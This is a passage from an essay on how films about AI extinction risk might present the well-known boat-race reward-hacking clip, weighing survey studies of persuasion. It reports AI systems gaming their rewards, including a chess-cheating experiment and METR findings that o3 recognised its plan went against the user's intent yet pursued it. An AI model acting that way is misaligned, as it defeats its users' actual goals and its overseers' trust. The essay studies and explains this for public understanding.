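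Anyone who states the missing premise explicitly has to deal with the objection that a smarter machine would know better, but raising objections may make the argument less persuasive. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal poll in which Americans each read one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity and estimated before and after how likely this was. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, 500 people read arguments without counterarguments, and 20 percent raised their estimates while 15 percent lowered them. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

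People rated a decoy the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, even though it was only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. So a film-maker who asks a test audience whether the boat clip was convincing may learn very little about whether they followed the argument. It would be better to ask what a smarter boat would do, and why.

A reader of the AI Impacts poll suggested following each counterargument with a reply. A good narrator would do this with the boat clip, raising the objection that a smarter machine would know better and answering it straight away. AI Impacts did not test this arrangement, and it described its poll as small and rough.

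First impressions may matter most for people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

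The moderator, Greg Kestin, had asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data and so may interpret human goals better. The study suggests this question might have meant more to the experts, but two people are far too few to tell, and the survey had no comparison group. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Still, newcomers seem easier to persuade than experts, and they are also less likely to notice a missing premise.

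None of these studies tested the boat, the arm or the hand.

### Dropping, keeping or pairing the clips

A film-maker could drop the clips, because they invite a misreading and other subjects may move the public more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The boat clip is concrete, but it shows a computer game in which viewers have nothing at stake.

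That is a good argument for a campaigner who wants signatures. It is less relevant to a teacher who wants people to understand how a machine could know what they meant and do something else, because Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people found compelling, not what they understood. Dropping the boat would also lose some of the clearest footage of what happens when able researchers choose a bad score. The cases that might replace it are mostly text and code, which are dull to watch.

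Another choice is to use the clips only to show that a system can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The accurate caption does this well, and a lesson on reinforcement learning needs nothing more. In a film about human extinction, however, viewers will assume that the boat is there for a reason and apply the lesson to superintelligence themselves. If the narrator doesn't say at that point whether a superintelligence would understand what we meant, viewers have to guess.

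The film-maker could instead follow the boat clip with a recent model that could state what its user wanted and still planned to act against it. This gives a real example of the step that Miles left out and makes the message more credible. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation that studied 1,200 Americans, reports that fear and the credibility of the message were key to raising people's sense of risk. Persuading people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear in winning their support for it. A narrator who shows only a ten-year-old game may frighten people but fail to convince anyone who uses a chatbot every day.

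Pairing the boat clip with one of a chatbot can also mislead, because the cut suggests that the first system developed into the second, although they learned in very different ways. The chess experiment makes a better story than METR's work on o3, but it is weaker evidence because the model may have treated the task as a puzzle. A narrator who uses the o3 work could still mislead viewers by merging two separate tests into a single scene in which o3 admits that its plan is wrong and then carries it out.

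A narration over the boat footage might go like this:

> Training rewarded this program for points and gave it no sign that its designers wanted a race. A newer system can recognise what people want. When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. In a separate test, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. So a system that can recognise what we want may still not do it.

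This takes 26 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. It attributes no hatred to either system and leaves open whether o3 was indifferent or following a stubborn habit. Changing "may not be enough" to "will not be enough" would claim more than METR found.
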